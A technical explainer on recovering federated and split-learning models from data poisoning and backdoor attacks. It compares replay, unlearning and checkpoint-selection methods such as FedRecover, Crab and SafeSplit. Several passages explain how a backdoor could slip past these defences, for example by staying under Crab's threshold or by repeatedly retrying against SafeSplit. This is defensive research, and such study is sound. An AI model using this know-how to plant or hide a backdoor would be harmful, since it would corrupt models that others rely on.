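Removal can be exact if the operator plans for it before training. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) for companies that must delete a user's data on request. Retraining involves chance, so even two clean runs produce different weights. Under SISA's standard, each possible model must therefore be as likely after removal as if the deleted data had never been there.

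SISA divides the data into S separate parts, called shards, and trains one sub-model on each. The sub-models never exchange gradients or weights. To classify an input, the system runs all of them and takes a vote or averages their predictions. A bad example can affect only one sub-model, so the operator has to retrain only that one. If the shards are equal in size, this is S times faster than retraining everything.

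Each shard also has R slices. Training begins with the first slice and adds the others one by one, and the operator saves a checkpoint before each addition. To remove an example, the operator goes back to the checkpoint from before its slice and trains again from there. The expected share of the shard's training that it has to repeat is

2/3 + 1/(3R)

which is the whole of it for one slice and approaches two thirds for many. Slicing therefore makes removal at most 1.5 times faster on average. With 20 shards and many slices, removing one example is about 30 times faster than full retraining.

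The same design would work for untrusted contributors if the operator put all of a contributor's work into one shard. The operator could then remove a bad update by rolling back only that shard. In the rollback example, 100 contributors lost 37,650 valid updates because of one attacker. If they had trained as 20 separate groups of five, only the attacker's group would have had to go back to round 1,100, losing 1,550 valid updates. The later work in the other 19 groups would need no correction, because none of it started from a poisoned model.

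The advantage shrinks as the number of removals grows. If K bad examples or contributors fall into shards at random, the expected share of shards that the operator has to retrain is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With 20 shards, the expected share that must be retrained is 5% for one attacker, 64% for 20 and 95% for 60. An attacker with many identities could therefore force almost complete retraining. *Machine Unlearning* likewise found that the savings from sharding disappeared once removals exceeded about three times the number of shards.

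Isolation lowers accuracy, since each sub-model learns from only a fraction of the data. On simple tasks such as recognising digits, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points once there were over 20 shards. On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a single model got 76% right, and sharding with a simple vote lowered this by almost 19 points on average. Averaging the sub-models' predictions instead of counting votes recovered less than two of those points. The operator also has to store a checkpoint for every slice of every shard, and run every sub-model each time someone uses the system.

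## Can training be replayed without the attacker while reusing honest work?

An operator who has kept a record of the run can replay it. The server goes back to a clean state, often the initial model, and runs the rounds again without the attacker.

Replay methods differ in how much new work they need from honest contributors. Some have these contributors recompute every update, which is retraining from scratch if the replay begins at the initial model. Others have the server reapply the honest updates it stored during the original training, so contributors compute nothing new. The rest combine stored updates with some new ones.

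### Applying stored updates unchanged

Stored honest updates stay valid through the round in which the attack begins, because contributors computed that round's updates before the first bad one took effect. In the rollback example, the last clean checkpoint was from round 1,100 and the attack began in round 1,131. An operator who had stored every update could reapply the honest ones from rounds 1,101 to 1,131 and recover those 31 rounds without any new training.

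Honest contributors computed their later updates on the damaged model, so reusing those updates in a replay can move the model the wrong way. Suppose a contributor's data fit best when a certain weight is 4. In the attacked run the weight had risen to 9, so the contributor sent a gradient of +5 to bring it down. In the same round of the replay, the weight is 3, and the contributor would send −1 to bring it up. With a learning rate of 0.1, the correct update moves the weight to 3.1, while the stored one moves it to 2.5, further from 4.

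When Cao and colleagues replayed only stored updates, the recovered models did little better than random guessing. *Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reported less damage. On shopping records, stored updates alone gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 94.9% for retraining. On CIFAR-10 images, they gave 40.8%, about 16 points below retraining. The results probably differ because of what each study removed. Liu and colleagues removed one ordinary contributor out of 20, so the replayed model stayed fairly close to the original, whereas in the tests by Cao and colleagues, a fifth of the contributors had attacked in every round.

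### Old step sizes, new directions

Liu and colleagues used stored updates alone only as a comparison for their own method, FedEraser. It takes the size of each step from the stored update and the direction from new work. In each replayed round, the honest contributors train briefly on the recovered model and send a new update Û. The server then stretches or shrinks it to the length of the stored update U:

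corrected update = |U| · Û/|Û|

FedEraser saves time because the server stores and replays only some of the rounds, such as every second one, and contributors do only part of their usual local training, such as half. Halving both should make replay four times faster than retraining. Liu and colleagues measured speed-ups of 3.4 to 4.8 times on four datasets, with accuracy on average 0.6 points below retraining. A later survey, also titled *Federated Unlearning* (2024), adds that the replay has to cover only the rounds since the unwanted contributor joined.

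FedEraser's weakness is that it still takes its step size from the attacked run. In the example, it combines the direction of the new gradient, −1, with the length of the stored update, +5, and so applies −5. This moves the weight in the right direction but five times too far. The original tests would not have revealed this because they contained no attacker. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, FedEraser did remove a backdoor, but more slowly than retraining.

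### FedRecover's estimates

FedRecover, the method of Cao and colleagues, needs new work in only about a tenth of the rounds. During the original run, the server stores the shared model and every contributor's update in every round. After expelling the attackers, it returns to the initial model and replays the same number of rounds. In most of them, it estimates what each honest contributor would have sent:

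ĝ = ḡ + H(ŵ − w̄)

Here ḡ is the contributor's stored update, w̄ is the original model in that round, ŵ is the recovered model in the same round, and H is the average curvature of the contributor's loss along the straight line between the two models. The correction has the same form as the first-order approximation for subtracting a bad update, but using the average curvature makes it exact for a smooth loss. In the example, the gradient and the weight both changed by 6, so the average curvature is 1. The formula gives 5 + 1 × (3 − 9) = −1, the update the contributor would have sent.

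The server cannot calculate H, so it estimates the correction with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that infers curvature from past changes. Whenever a contributor computes a real update during the replay, the server records how far the recovered model was from the original one and how far the new update was from the stored one. For a single weight, dividing the second difference by the first gives the curvature. Suppose that in an earlier round the recovered weight was 10 below the original and the contributor's new update was 9 below the stored one. The estimated curvature is 0.9, and the estimated update is 5 + 0.9 × (−6) = −0.4. This has the right sign but is less than half the correct size.

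With many weights, L-BFGS combines the last few pairs to estimate the product H(ŵ − w̄) without writing out H. Cao and colleagues kept two pairs per contributor. Two pairs describe the curvature in only a few directions, and the method assumes one common value for all the others. The estimates are therefore best when the gap between the recovered and original models keeps pointing in similar directions. Each contributor also needs its own pairs. When Cao and colleagues used one curvature estimate for everyone, as an earlier detection method had done, accuracy could fall almost to random guessing.

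Errors accumulate because each estimate adds a small error to the recovered model, and the next estimate starts from that model. The server therefore asks contributors for real updates at four points. During warm-up it collects the first pairs, and during periodic correction it replaces them with newer ones. In abnormality fixing, it asks a contributor for the real update if any value in the estimate exceeds a threshold. The server sets this threshold from the stored honest updates, so that at most one in a million of their values exceeds it in any round. Final tuning removes some of the remaining error at the end.

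Cao and colleagues left these steps out one at a time in a replay after the Trim attack. The table shows the share of test examples that the recovered model got wrong:

| Step left out | When the server asks for real updates | Error on digits | Error on shopping records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All of the times below | 7% | 13% |
| Warm-up | First 20 rounds | Cannot run | Cannot run |
| Periodic correction | Every tenth round | 37% | 35% |
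| Abnormality fixing | When an estimate is unusually large | 26% | 14% |
| Final tuning | Last 5 rounds | 9% | 18% |

The saving follows from the schedule. If T is the number of rounds, Tw the warm-up rounds, Tf the final rounds and Tc the interval between corrections, each contributor computes about

Tw + Tf + (T − Tw − Tf)/Tc

updates. In a run of 2,000 rounds, that is 20 + 5 + 197 = 222, which saves 89% of the work of retraining. Abnormality fixing adds a few more rounds, and the measured saving on digits was 88%. Without periodic correction, the schedule alone would have saved almost 99%, but the measured saving was only 93%. The estimates had drifted so far that abnormality fixing had to step in much more often.

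### How well FedRecover worked

Cao and colleagues tested the method on pictures of digits and of clothing, shopping records and phone sensor readings. The sensor data came from 30 people, each treated as one contributor, and the other tests had 100 contributors. The attackers, usually 20% of the contributors, used either the Trim attack or a backdoor. The server combined updates by plain averaging, the median or the trimmed mean, and used the same rule in the replay. All the networks were small, with at most two convolutional layers or two hidden layers.

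FedRecover came close to retraining in both error rate and attack success rate across these tests. One of the hardest was the digit test in which 40 of 100 contributors had planted a backdoor despite the trimmed mean. In that test, FedRecover and retraining both cut the attack success rate from 100% to 1%, and both recovered models misclassified 7% of ordinary images. FedRecover required 88% less work from the contributors than retraining.

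To check whether the estimates were really needed, Cao and colleagues also ran a version that trained only in the scheduled rounds with real updates and skipped the rest. This is retraining from scratch cut short after about 222 rounds. The results are for digits with 20 malicious contributors:

| Aggregation rule | Error after Trim attack, with estimates | Without estimates | Backdoor success, with estimates | Without estimates |
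|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 5% | 52% | 0% | 18% |
| Median | 8% | 67% | 1% | 8% |
| Trimmed mean | 7% | 61% | 1% | 15% |

The estimates clearly help a great deal. No attacker took part in the training without them, so the backdoor figures for that run probably reflect a half-trained model that often picks the target digit by mistake. The comparison keeps the original learning rate, which favours FedRecover, because an operator who could run only 222 rounds would probably choose a higher one.

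Having each contributor train on more data between exchanges also shortens retraining. With 50 small batches per round instead of one, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as much computation. FedRecover is therefore most attractive when computing power is the main constraint.

An operator that has its own clean data could also skip the replay and continue training the poisoned model on that data. In the digit tests, this approach needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover. It did much worse when the clean set had a different mix of digits from the contributors' data.

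FedRecover saves less when contributors hold very different data, because more estimates cross the abnormality threshold. The main results also assume that the operator has caught every attacker.

### What FedRecover costs the server

The 88% saving covers only the contributors' work. The server also has to store every update, which took up to 200 GB in the tests. Cao and colleagues estimate that a small image model with a million contributors, each taking part in 100 rounds, would need about 100 TB.

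The server also has to calculate an estimate for every honest contributor in most rounds. The computation for each estimate should grow in proportion to the number of weights, because the algorithm Cao and colleagues published only multiplies a few vectors with one entry per weight and inverts a very small matrix. They say it grows in proportion to the square of the number of weights, which would rule out large models, but this looks too pessimistic.

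Even so, computing the estimates can take longer than the training they replace. It did in the digit tests by Zhao and colleagues, where FedRecover was also less accurate than retraining. Part of the accuracy gap may come from how contributors trained. FedRecover's formula treats an update as a gradient computed at one set of model weights. This fits most of the original tests, in which each contributor processed one small batch per round. Zhao and colleagues had each contributor make five passes over its data per round with momentum, so an update combined gradients computed at many different sets of weights.

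### How far the recovered model can drift

Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on the distance between the recovered model ŵ and the model w that retraining would produce. After t rounds,

‖ŵ(t) − w(t)‖ ≤ rᵗ·‖ŵ(0) − w(0)‖ + ηM(1 − rᵗ)/(1 − r), where r = √(1 − ημ)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. M is the largest error in any estimated update, η is the learning rate, and μ is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction. In each round, honest training shrinks the existing gap to at most r times its size, and a wrong estimate adds at most ηM. Adding up these contributions over t rounds gives the formula.

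If both runs start from the same initial model, the first term is zero and the gap never exceeds ηM/(1 − r), which is roughly 2M/μ. With a learning rate of 0.1, this limit is about 1.9M when μ = 1 and about 200M when μ = 0.01.

The proof requires the loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. Neural networks don't meet this condition because their loss is flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. As μ approaches zero, the limit grows without bound. The proof also assumes plain averaging, detection of every attacker and a finite M. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail for neural networks and rely on their experiments instead.

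FedRecover never applies the attacker's updates, so a backdoor can return only through honest updates that contributors computed on the backdoored model. Backdoors last longest in flat directions. In a perfectly flat direction, however, those honest updates are the same as they would have been on a clean model, so replaying them does not bring the backdoor back, even without the guarantee. The low attack success rates in the tests are consistent with this.

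### Replay without exposing anyone's updates

Updates can reveal private training data, so attackers have a reason to break into a server that stores them. *PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts FedRecover's approach to a network without a central server. Contributors store one another's updates in a form that none of them can read alone.

They use Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a number as the value of a random polynomial at x = 0 and gives each party the polynomial's value at a different point. Suppose one contributor hides 5 in the line 5 + 2x and another hides 3 in the line 3 + 4x. The party at x = 1 receives 7 and 7, and the party at x = 2 receives 9 and 11. Neither party can work out the hidden numbers alone. If they publish only their totals, 14 and 20, the line through (1, 14) and (2, 20) has the value 8 at x = 0, the sum of the hidden numbers. With polynomials of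 higher degree, more parties must cooperate to recover a secret.

During the replay, each contributor runs L-BFGS on its own shares, and the group combines the results into an estimate of the total honest update. This generally gives a different result from running L-BFGS on the real gradient differences, because combining shares gives the right answer for sums, but L-BFGS also multiplies and divides the differences by one another. The proof in *PDLRecover* defines the combined result as the curvature estimate without showing that it matches the one computed from the real differences. The proof also adopts FedRecover's error bound, including its assumption of strong convexity.

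The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments, which had 200 contributors, 10 to 60 of them malicious. Contributors computed real updates in the first and last 25 of 1,000 rounds and in every thirtieth round in between, about 80 in total. Accuracy was about 91% on the digit and clothing datasets and 92% on phone sensor data, each roughly two percentage points below retraining. Although contributors computed real updates in 92% fewer rounds, the running time fell by only about a third. On digits with ten attackers, for example, it fell from 679 to 439 seconds.

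The experiments provide little evidence about backdoors. Li and colleagues describe the attack as a backdoor but report only ordinary accuracy, not the attack success rate. They also give "birds" as the target class for both image datasets, although one contains digits and the other clothing.

In their comparison, FedRecover nearly matched retraining on digits, with 94.7% accuracy against 95.4%, but fell well short on clothing, with 85.8% against 94.9%. As developers of a rival method, they had less reason to tune FedRecover carefully, but two separate groups have now found it less accurate than the original tests suggested.

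Secret sharing also multiplies storage, because each contributor keeps a share of every other contributor's updates, and each share is as long as the update itself. Together, 200 contributors store about 200 times as much as a single FedRecover server would.

### Exact replay from a training log

An operator that has the training data does not need estimates, because it can repeat the run exactly and leave out only the bad examples. Abdullah X (2025) built such a system for language models in *Unlearning at Scale*. During training, the system writes a 32-byte record for every small batch, including the random seed, the learning rate and the step number. A separate list identifies the examples in each batch. For the largest model tested, the records and the list together took up 4.1 MB, compared with 11.1 GB for one checkpoint.

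To remove some examples, the system loads the latest checkpoint from before training first used any of them. It then reruns the batches after that checkpoint with the same seeds and learning rates, replacing each removed example with a dummy text that has zero weight. The loss of each batch is a sum, because averaging over fewer examples would give each of the others more weight. If a training step has no valid examples left, the system skips it, because AdamW's stored momentum would otherwise change the model's parameters.

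X tested the system by further training existing models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In every test, the replay produced exactly the same weights and optimiser state, bit for bit, as a separate run without the removed examples. The two runs shared much of their code, so comparing them would not reveal a mistake in the shared part. The match also depends on how the separate run handles the gaps left by the removed examples. When X moved the remaining examples up to fill the gaps, the final weights were different, although the model had learned from the same data.

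Exact replay reuses the honest contributors' data and schedule but repeats all their computation from the checkpoint onwards. If m bad examples are scattered at random through a run, the expected share that the operator has to repeat is about

m/(m + 1)

Removing one randomly placed example means repeating half the run on average, and removing 20 means repeating 95%. Removing a random 5% of the examples from the 2.8-billion-parameter model took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run, which took 3,183. Undoing a late attack takes less computation. When the bad examples all came late in a run of the smallest model, the system had to repeat 41% of the steps.

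Exact replay therefore saves no computation compared with plain rollback, but the operator can run it without waiting for contributors to return, and others can check the result. It also removes forged updates, because it recomputes every update from the data.

All of X's tests used a single GPU. Different machines can give slightly different results for the same calculation because they may add numbers in a different order, and computers round after every addition. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of these operations so that different types of hardware produce identical bits. The paper also describes a way to check untrusted work by having several machines run the same program,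 and puts the total overhead, including the repeated work, at less than ten times.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained at Gensyn using RepOps on a cluster of machines that combined their gradients in a fixed order. Anyone can recompute a training step on a single consumer device and check that the result matches the published one bit for bit. The order of the training text depends only on the dataset and the random seed, so changing the number of machines does not change which text is used at each step. An operator could use the same design to reassign an expelled contributor's batches without changing the rest of the schedule.

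Donaghy and colleagues built the system for auditing, and using it to remove an attacker would be slower. Auditors can check many steps at once because the original run already produced each step's starting state. In a replay without the attacker, every corrected step changes the starting state of the next, so the steps have to run in order. Since replaying the whole run on one device is impractical, the operator would again need a cluster.

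Federated learning poses a different problem because the operator has no data to replay. Yin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization*, start from a training method that makes updates very small to store. Each contributor picks a random direction z, moves the weights a short distance h both ways along it, and measures the loss ℓ at both points. The slope in that direction is

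(ℓ(w + hz) − ℓ(w − hz))/(2h)

If the losses are 3.2 and 3.0 and h is 0.1, the slope is (3.2 − 3.0) / (2 × 0.1) = 1. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate the random direction z, so the seed and the slope describe the whole update. The server can keep a complete history of the run by storing these two numbers for each update, instead of a list of numbers as long as the model's.

When someone asks to delete an example, the contributors keep all the updates before the first one that used it and repeat the rest. A second version of the method adds random noise to every update during training. Because of the noise, an affected update might also have occurred without the deleted example, and a random test decides whether the contributors can keep that update. The resulting model has the same probability distribution as a retrained one, a standard that SISA also meets. The method took up to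 56% less time than retraining.

These savings depend on each example appearing in only a few updates. If an attacker has taken part in most rounds since the start, there is almost no unaffected history to keep.

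## How is a clean enough starting point found?

FedRecover and FedEraser both return to the initial model, which no contributor has influenced, but they then have to replay the whole run. Starting from a later checkpoint would save work, but the operator often doesn't know when the attack began, so it has to weigh that saving against the risk that the attack has already affected the checkpoint.

Crab, SafeSplit and SCOUT use different evidence to choose a starting point. Crab measures how much the identified attackers had changed the model by each stored round. SafeSplit looks for unusual changes after each client's turn in split learning. SCOUT reruns parts of the computation to check that the machines are producing correct numbers.

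### Recent or clean

Suppose the operator can express the harm from restoring a contaminated checkpoint as a number of lost rounds. The expected cost of choosing a checkpoint is then

rounds to repeat + chance of contamination × harm

In the rollback example, the operator stopped training after round 1,480. Suppose it is unsure when the attack began and makes these guesses:

| Checkpoint | Rounds to repeat | Chance of contamination | Expected cost if harm is 5,000 rounds | Expected cost if harm is 20,000 rounds |
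|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1,400 | 80 | 90% | 4,580 | 18,080 |
| Round 1,100 | 380 | 10% | 880 | 2,380 |
| Round 400 | 1,080 | 1% | 1,130 | 1,280 |

Round 1,100 is the best choice for the smaller harm and round 400 for the larger one. Honest training tends to repair the damage from an untargeted attack, so the operator can often accept some contamination after one. A possible backdoor is a reason to choose an older checkpoint.

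It is difficult to estimate the chance that a checkpoint is contaminated. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) has the server discard a round and restore the last approved checkpoint if the estimated loss is more than γ times the previous round's. Continuing to train without restoring a checkpoint is not always enough, as the paper reports that training sometimes failed to regain its accuracy after a severe attack, even after several rounds without attacks. With γ = 1.1 and a previous loss of 0.50, any loss above 0.55 triggers the rule. But an attacker who raises the loss by 1% per round never triggers it, although the loss is 64% higher after 50 rounds. A backdoor that leaves the loss unchanged doesn't trigger it either.

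### What Crab stores

In *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024) present Crab, a method designed to reduce both storage and replay. They argue that some rounds and contributors matter more than others, and that attackers have usually done little damage in the first few rounds.

During training, the server holds recent models and updates in a temporary buffer. Each time the loss has fallen by another 10%, the server decides which of the buffered rounds to keep. It ranks them by how much the model's predictions changed from one round to the next, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

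Σ p·log(p/q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the earlier and later models give each possible answer. If the earlier model gives two answers 50% each, the divergence is 0.02 when the later model gives them 60% and 40%, and 0.51 when it gives them 90% and 10%. The server keeps the 60% of rounds with the largest changes.

In each of those rounds, the server keeps updates from the 70% of contributors whose updates are closest in direction to the combined update. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Keeping 70% of the updates in 60% of the rounds leaves 42% of the full history, so records that take up 200 GB under FedRecover would take up 84 GB.

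The formulas for the loss and the KL divergence use the full training dataset, which a federated server does not have, so in practice the operator would need some data of its own or help from contributors. The server also empties its buffer only when the loss has fallen far enough, so an untargeted attack that stops the loss from falling would make the server hold every update until the attack ends.

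### How Crab chooses a round

Once the operator has identified the attackers, Crab compares each stored round's average update with the average without the attackers' updates. If the honest updates for one weight average 3 and the attackers bring the overall average down to 1, their effect is 2. With many weights, the effect is the length of the difference between the two averages. The sensitivity S(j) is the sum of these effects up to stored round j.

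Crab compares this sum with the influence of the honest contributors. In each round, their influence is the difference between their average update and the previous stored round's combined update. If H(j) is the sum of the lengths of these differences, Crab restores the latest round for which

S(j) ≤ β·H(j)

The printed formula adds the honest differences as vectors, but the total must be a length to be compared with S(j). Jiang and colleagues set β to 0.3. Suppose the honest influence is 1 in every round, and the attackers' effects in the first four rounds are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The attackers' running totals are then 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.3, while the limits are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. The total first exceeds its limit in the fourth round, so Crab rolls back to the third.

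From there, the honest contributors replay the later stored rounds as in FedEraser, computing new update directions but reusing the stored step sizes. Because those step sizes come from the attacked run, Crab has the same weakness as FedEraser.

Because both sums start at the beginning of the run, a long honest period gives a late attacker a large allowance. In the rollback example, the attack covered rounds 1,131 to 1,480. Suppose the server stored every round, and the attacker's effect and the honest influence were both 1 per round. By round 1,480, S would be 350, which is below the limit of 0.3 × 1,480 = 444, so Crab would choose the newest model, which contains the entire attack. Starting both sums when the attacker joined would reduce this problem, but an attacker who behaved honestly for long enough could still build up an allowance.

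Crab can also miss an attacker's effect because the server keeps only some contributors' updates and can measure only those. Suppose nine contributors send +1 and an attacker sends −5. The attacker lowers the average from 1 to 0.4, but its update points the opposite way from the combined one, so the server ranks it last and discards it. Crab then measures the attacker's effect as zero. Jiang and colleagues take a missing update as a sign that the attacker had little influence, but this update is missing because it opposed the majority.

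### Crab's results

The tests ran for 40 rounds with 20 contributors, of whom 10%, 25% or 50% were malicious, and used pictures of digits, clothing and everyday objects. Crab rolled the model back to rounds 5 to 7 when few contributors were malicious, and to round 2 or 3 when half were.

Choosing a later starting point saved little in these tests. With 60% of the rounds stored, a replay from the initial model would take 24 rounds. Starting from round 2 or 3 reduces this to 22 or 23, and starting from rounds 5 to 7 reduces it to about 20. Most of the saving comes from storing and replaying fewer rounds. The attackers appear to have been active from the start, which leaves few clean rounds to keep. The saving could be much larger for an attack that began late, if the sensitivity score correctly identified when it began.

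In the hardest backdoor test on digits, half of the contributors were malicious and the poisoned model's ordinary accuracy fell to 46.7%. Crab raised it to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for retraining from scratch. The attack success rate fell to about 10% across the three datasets. Jiang and colleagues point out that about a tenth of the test images already belonged to the target class, so a clean model would score roughly the same. But most attackers would try to avoid halving ordinary accuracy, because that makes a backdoor easy to notice.

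Crab also recovered from an attack that Jiang and colleagues call the Trim attack, with accuracies of 89.4% on digits, 87.7% on clothing and 63.1% on everyday objects. Their version picks a random tenth of the model's parameters and adds noise to them or replaces them with random numbers. In Fang and colleagues' tests, random values did much less damage than the original Trim attack. Crab's results are therefore little evidence of whether it can recover from the original attack.

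On the digits task, a replay round took 0.68 seconds with Crab and 1.47 seconds with retraining. On the larger CIFAR-10 task, the times were 11.64 and 12.14 seconds, so almost all the time saved there came from running fewer rounds. When the server stored only 30% of the rounds, the recovered model was less accurate than in any other setting tested, and the attack success rate was close to 15%.

Zhao and colleagues may have left out Crab's rollback in their comparison, since they describe Crab as starting from scratch and ran it for as many rounds as the original training. Its weaker results there may therefore not test how it chooses a starting point.

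### Can a backdoor pass the threshold?

Jiang and colleagues tested several values of the threshold β. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 moved the starting point later and reduced accuracy only from 81.3% to 80.5%. At 0.9, accuracy became erratic and fell noticeably because the starting model already contained too much of the attack. These results support using a low threshold to protect ordinary accuracy. They don't show which thresholds would let a backdoor through, because the researchers didn't report the attack success rate for this test.

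A small backdoor could pass because the sensitivity score measures only the length of a change, not its effect. If honest training moves each of a model's million weights by 0.01, the total change has length √1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10, and the limit at β = 0.3 is 3. An attacker who moves 100 weights by 0.2 each makes a change of length √100 × 0.2 = 2, which is below the limit even though each of those weights moved 20 times as far as in honest training.

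*FedSurrogate* (2026) describes Neurotoxin, an attack that confines malicious updates to weights that honest contributors rarely change, so the backdoor can last long after the attacker leaves. If Crab restored a model with this kind of backdoor, replaying honest contributors' updates might not remove it either.

An operator worried about backdoors could set β to zero. Crab would then restore the latest model on which the attackers had no measured effect. If the server had kept all the attackers' updates, this would be the last stored state before the attack. The operator would lose more of the honest contributors' work, but would no longer have to judge how much contamination is safe.

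The word "certified" in the paper's title refers to a limit on the distance between Crab's recovered model and a retrained one. In the proof, both runs start from the model that Crab restored. The limit is the sum of how far each run can move from that point, and it grows with the number of rounds. If the restored model contains a backdoor, both runs start with it, so the limit does not show that the starting point is clean.

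### Checking after every turn

Crab requires the attackers' identities before it can choose a checkpoint. SafeSplit, Rieger and colleagues' defence for U-shaped split learning, chooses one after every client's turn without this information. Clients train one after another, so if the server catches a backdoor straight away, it discards only one client's work. If it waited until everyone had trained, it would also have to discard the work of every client who followed the attacker.

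The server keeps a copy of the backbone, its own part of the network, from each of the last N turns, where N is the number of clients. After each turn, it calculates two scores for every stored copy. Both scores are based on the idea that a backdoor contradicts what the model has learned from honest data, so planting one requires unusual changes.

The frequency score is based on the change that a client made to the backbone. The server applies a discrete cosine transform, which separates broad patterns in a table of numbers from fine detail. A row of changes such as 1, 1, 1, 1 is a broad pattern, or low frequency, while 1, −1, 1, −1 is mostly fine detail, or high frequency. Earlier research found that a network learning new behaviour changes mainly at low frequencies, and later at high frequencies. The server therefore compares only the low-frequency parts of the clients' changes. A copy's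 score is the sum of its distances to its N/2 + 1 nearest neighbours. Leaving out more distant copies stops attackers from making honest models look suspicious by submitting extreme ones.

The rotation score measures how the direction of the weights changes. The angle between two versions of the backbone, B and B′, is

θ = arccos(B·B′ / (‖B‖‖B′‖))

If two weights change from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the angle between the old and new weights is about 16 degrees. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not change this angle, so an attacker cannot hide a change in direction by rescaling. For each copy, the server adds up the smallest angles to the others and calculates how quickly this total changes from turn to turn.

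A copy passes if it is among the N/2 + 1 lowest on both scores. The next client starts from the newest copy that passes, along with that copy's head and tail. With ten clients, if the tenth client's copy fails and the ninth's passes, the next client continues from the ninth's. SafeSplit assumes at most N/2 − 1 malicious clients, or four out of ten.

Because SafeSplit ranks the copies in this way, some always fail. With ten copies and no ties, four fall outside the lowest six on each score even if every client is honest, so SafeSplit can discard honest work. In a test without attackers, accuracy after 50 rounds was 66.6% with SafeSplit and 69.3% without it.

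### Skipping a client without banning it

SafeSplit skips a suspicious model but lets the client that trained it take part again in the next round, because honest clients sometimes fail the check. A permanent ban would exclude honest clients whose data are unusual, and the model could miss examples that no other client has.

The drawback is that attackers can keep trying. Two malicious clients get 100 attempts in 50 rounds. If the check had an independent 1% chance of missing each attempt, it would have a 63% chance of missing at least one. Honest training might still wear away a backdoor that got through, but the checks would be less likely to detect it later. The frequency score measures only the latest client's change, so an honest client's change to a backdoored model could look normal. After another N turns, the server would also have deleted every copy from before the attack.

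Rieger and colleagues' main tests used ten clients, two of them malicious. A pixel trigger is a coloured rectangle added to an image. The semantic trigger is a striped background that makes the model classify cars as birds.

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success without defence | With SafeSplit | Accuracy without defence | With SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, semantic | 59.3% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
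| CIFAR-10, pixel | 100.0% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| Digits, pixel | 86.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Clothing, pixel | 79.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, pixel | 93.3% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| Traffic signs, pixel | 30.0% | 0.6% | 58.0% | 63.7% |

SafeSplit also kept the success rate at zero when up to 40% of clients were malicious and when the clients' data differed more. The networks ranged from about 0.4 million to 67 million parameters. All the tests used image classifiers, so they don't show whether the same signs would reveal a backdoor in a language model.

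*SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) followed the original set-up of ten clients with two attackers, but reported much weaker results for SafeSplit. SafeSplit reduced the attack success rate from 94% to 32% on CIFAR-10, from 92% to 23% on a dataset of digits, and from 87% to 27% on CINIC-10, a larger image dataset. On ImageNette, a small part of ImageNet, it reduced the rate from 72% to 15%.

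Mistakes by the image classifier explain only part of these rates. Rieger and colleagues found that a clean model chose the target class for 10.5% of images with a red rectangle, partly because the rectangle covered some of the picture. But Dou and colleagues got rates of 4% to 8% with their own defence, so SafeSplit probably left some of the backdoor in place. They may have tuned SafeSplit less carefully than their own method, but the gap is still too large for an operator to expect the near-zero rates originally reported.

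The SecureSplit defence filters the clients' data instead of choosing a checkpoint. It removes intermediate values that lie too far from the median of those the clients send, before the server trains on them. This avoids the need for rollback when the filter works, but SecureSplit has no way to recover if poisoned data gets through.

### Favouring the newest state

ZORRO, by Sheybani and colleagues, sets an explicit preference for recent backbones. The server keeps several, and each client scores them for poison risk after its own training. The next client uses the one with the lowest score. To keep training from stalling, ZORRO multiplies the newest backbone's score by a factor β when that backbone is likely to be benign. If the newest backbone scores 0.5 and an older one scores 0.4, a factor of 0.7 lowers the newest to 0.35, so the next client uses the newest.

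In each round of scoring, ZORRO also deletes one model from the list, choosing one that looks poisoned or, if none does, the oldest. If a backdoor goes unnoticed for long enough, ZORRO can therefore delete every clean copy, as can happen in SafeSplit.

In ZORRO the clients run the check themselves, so a malicious client could report false scores. To prevent this, each client supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it calculated the scores correctly without revealing its private inputs. The next client verifies the proof before training. This stops clients from faking the check, but the scoring method can still miss a backdoor.

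### Certifying a checkpoint by recomputation

Storage systems often protect a checkpoint with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file. If the code still matches when the operator loads the file, the contents have not changed since the file was saved. But the training state may already have been wrong when it was saved. If a faulty chip corrupts the weights before the save, the checksum will still match.

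Wang's fault-finding system, SCOUT, looks for evidence that the machines were calculating correctly around the time of the checkpoint. In a data-parallel run, several machines hold the same part of the model. SCOUT gives them identical inputs and random seeds, has them recompute a layer or part of an optimiser step, and reduces each result to a 64-bit signature. Healthy machines should produce identical signatures. If more than half of the machines produce the same signature, SCOUT reports the others as faulty. With only two machines, it can detect a mismatch but not identify the faulty machine.

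Checking one layer at a time keeps the cost low. If a model has N similar layers and SCOUT tests V inputs on one of them every I steps, the extra work is about

V/(I·N)

of the training computation. With three inputs, a test every 20 steps and 50 layers, this is 0.3%. Wang did not measure the effect on the speed of a full training run.

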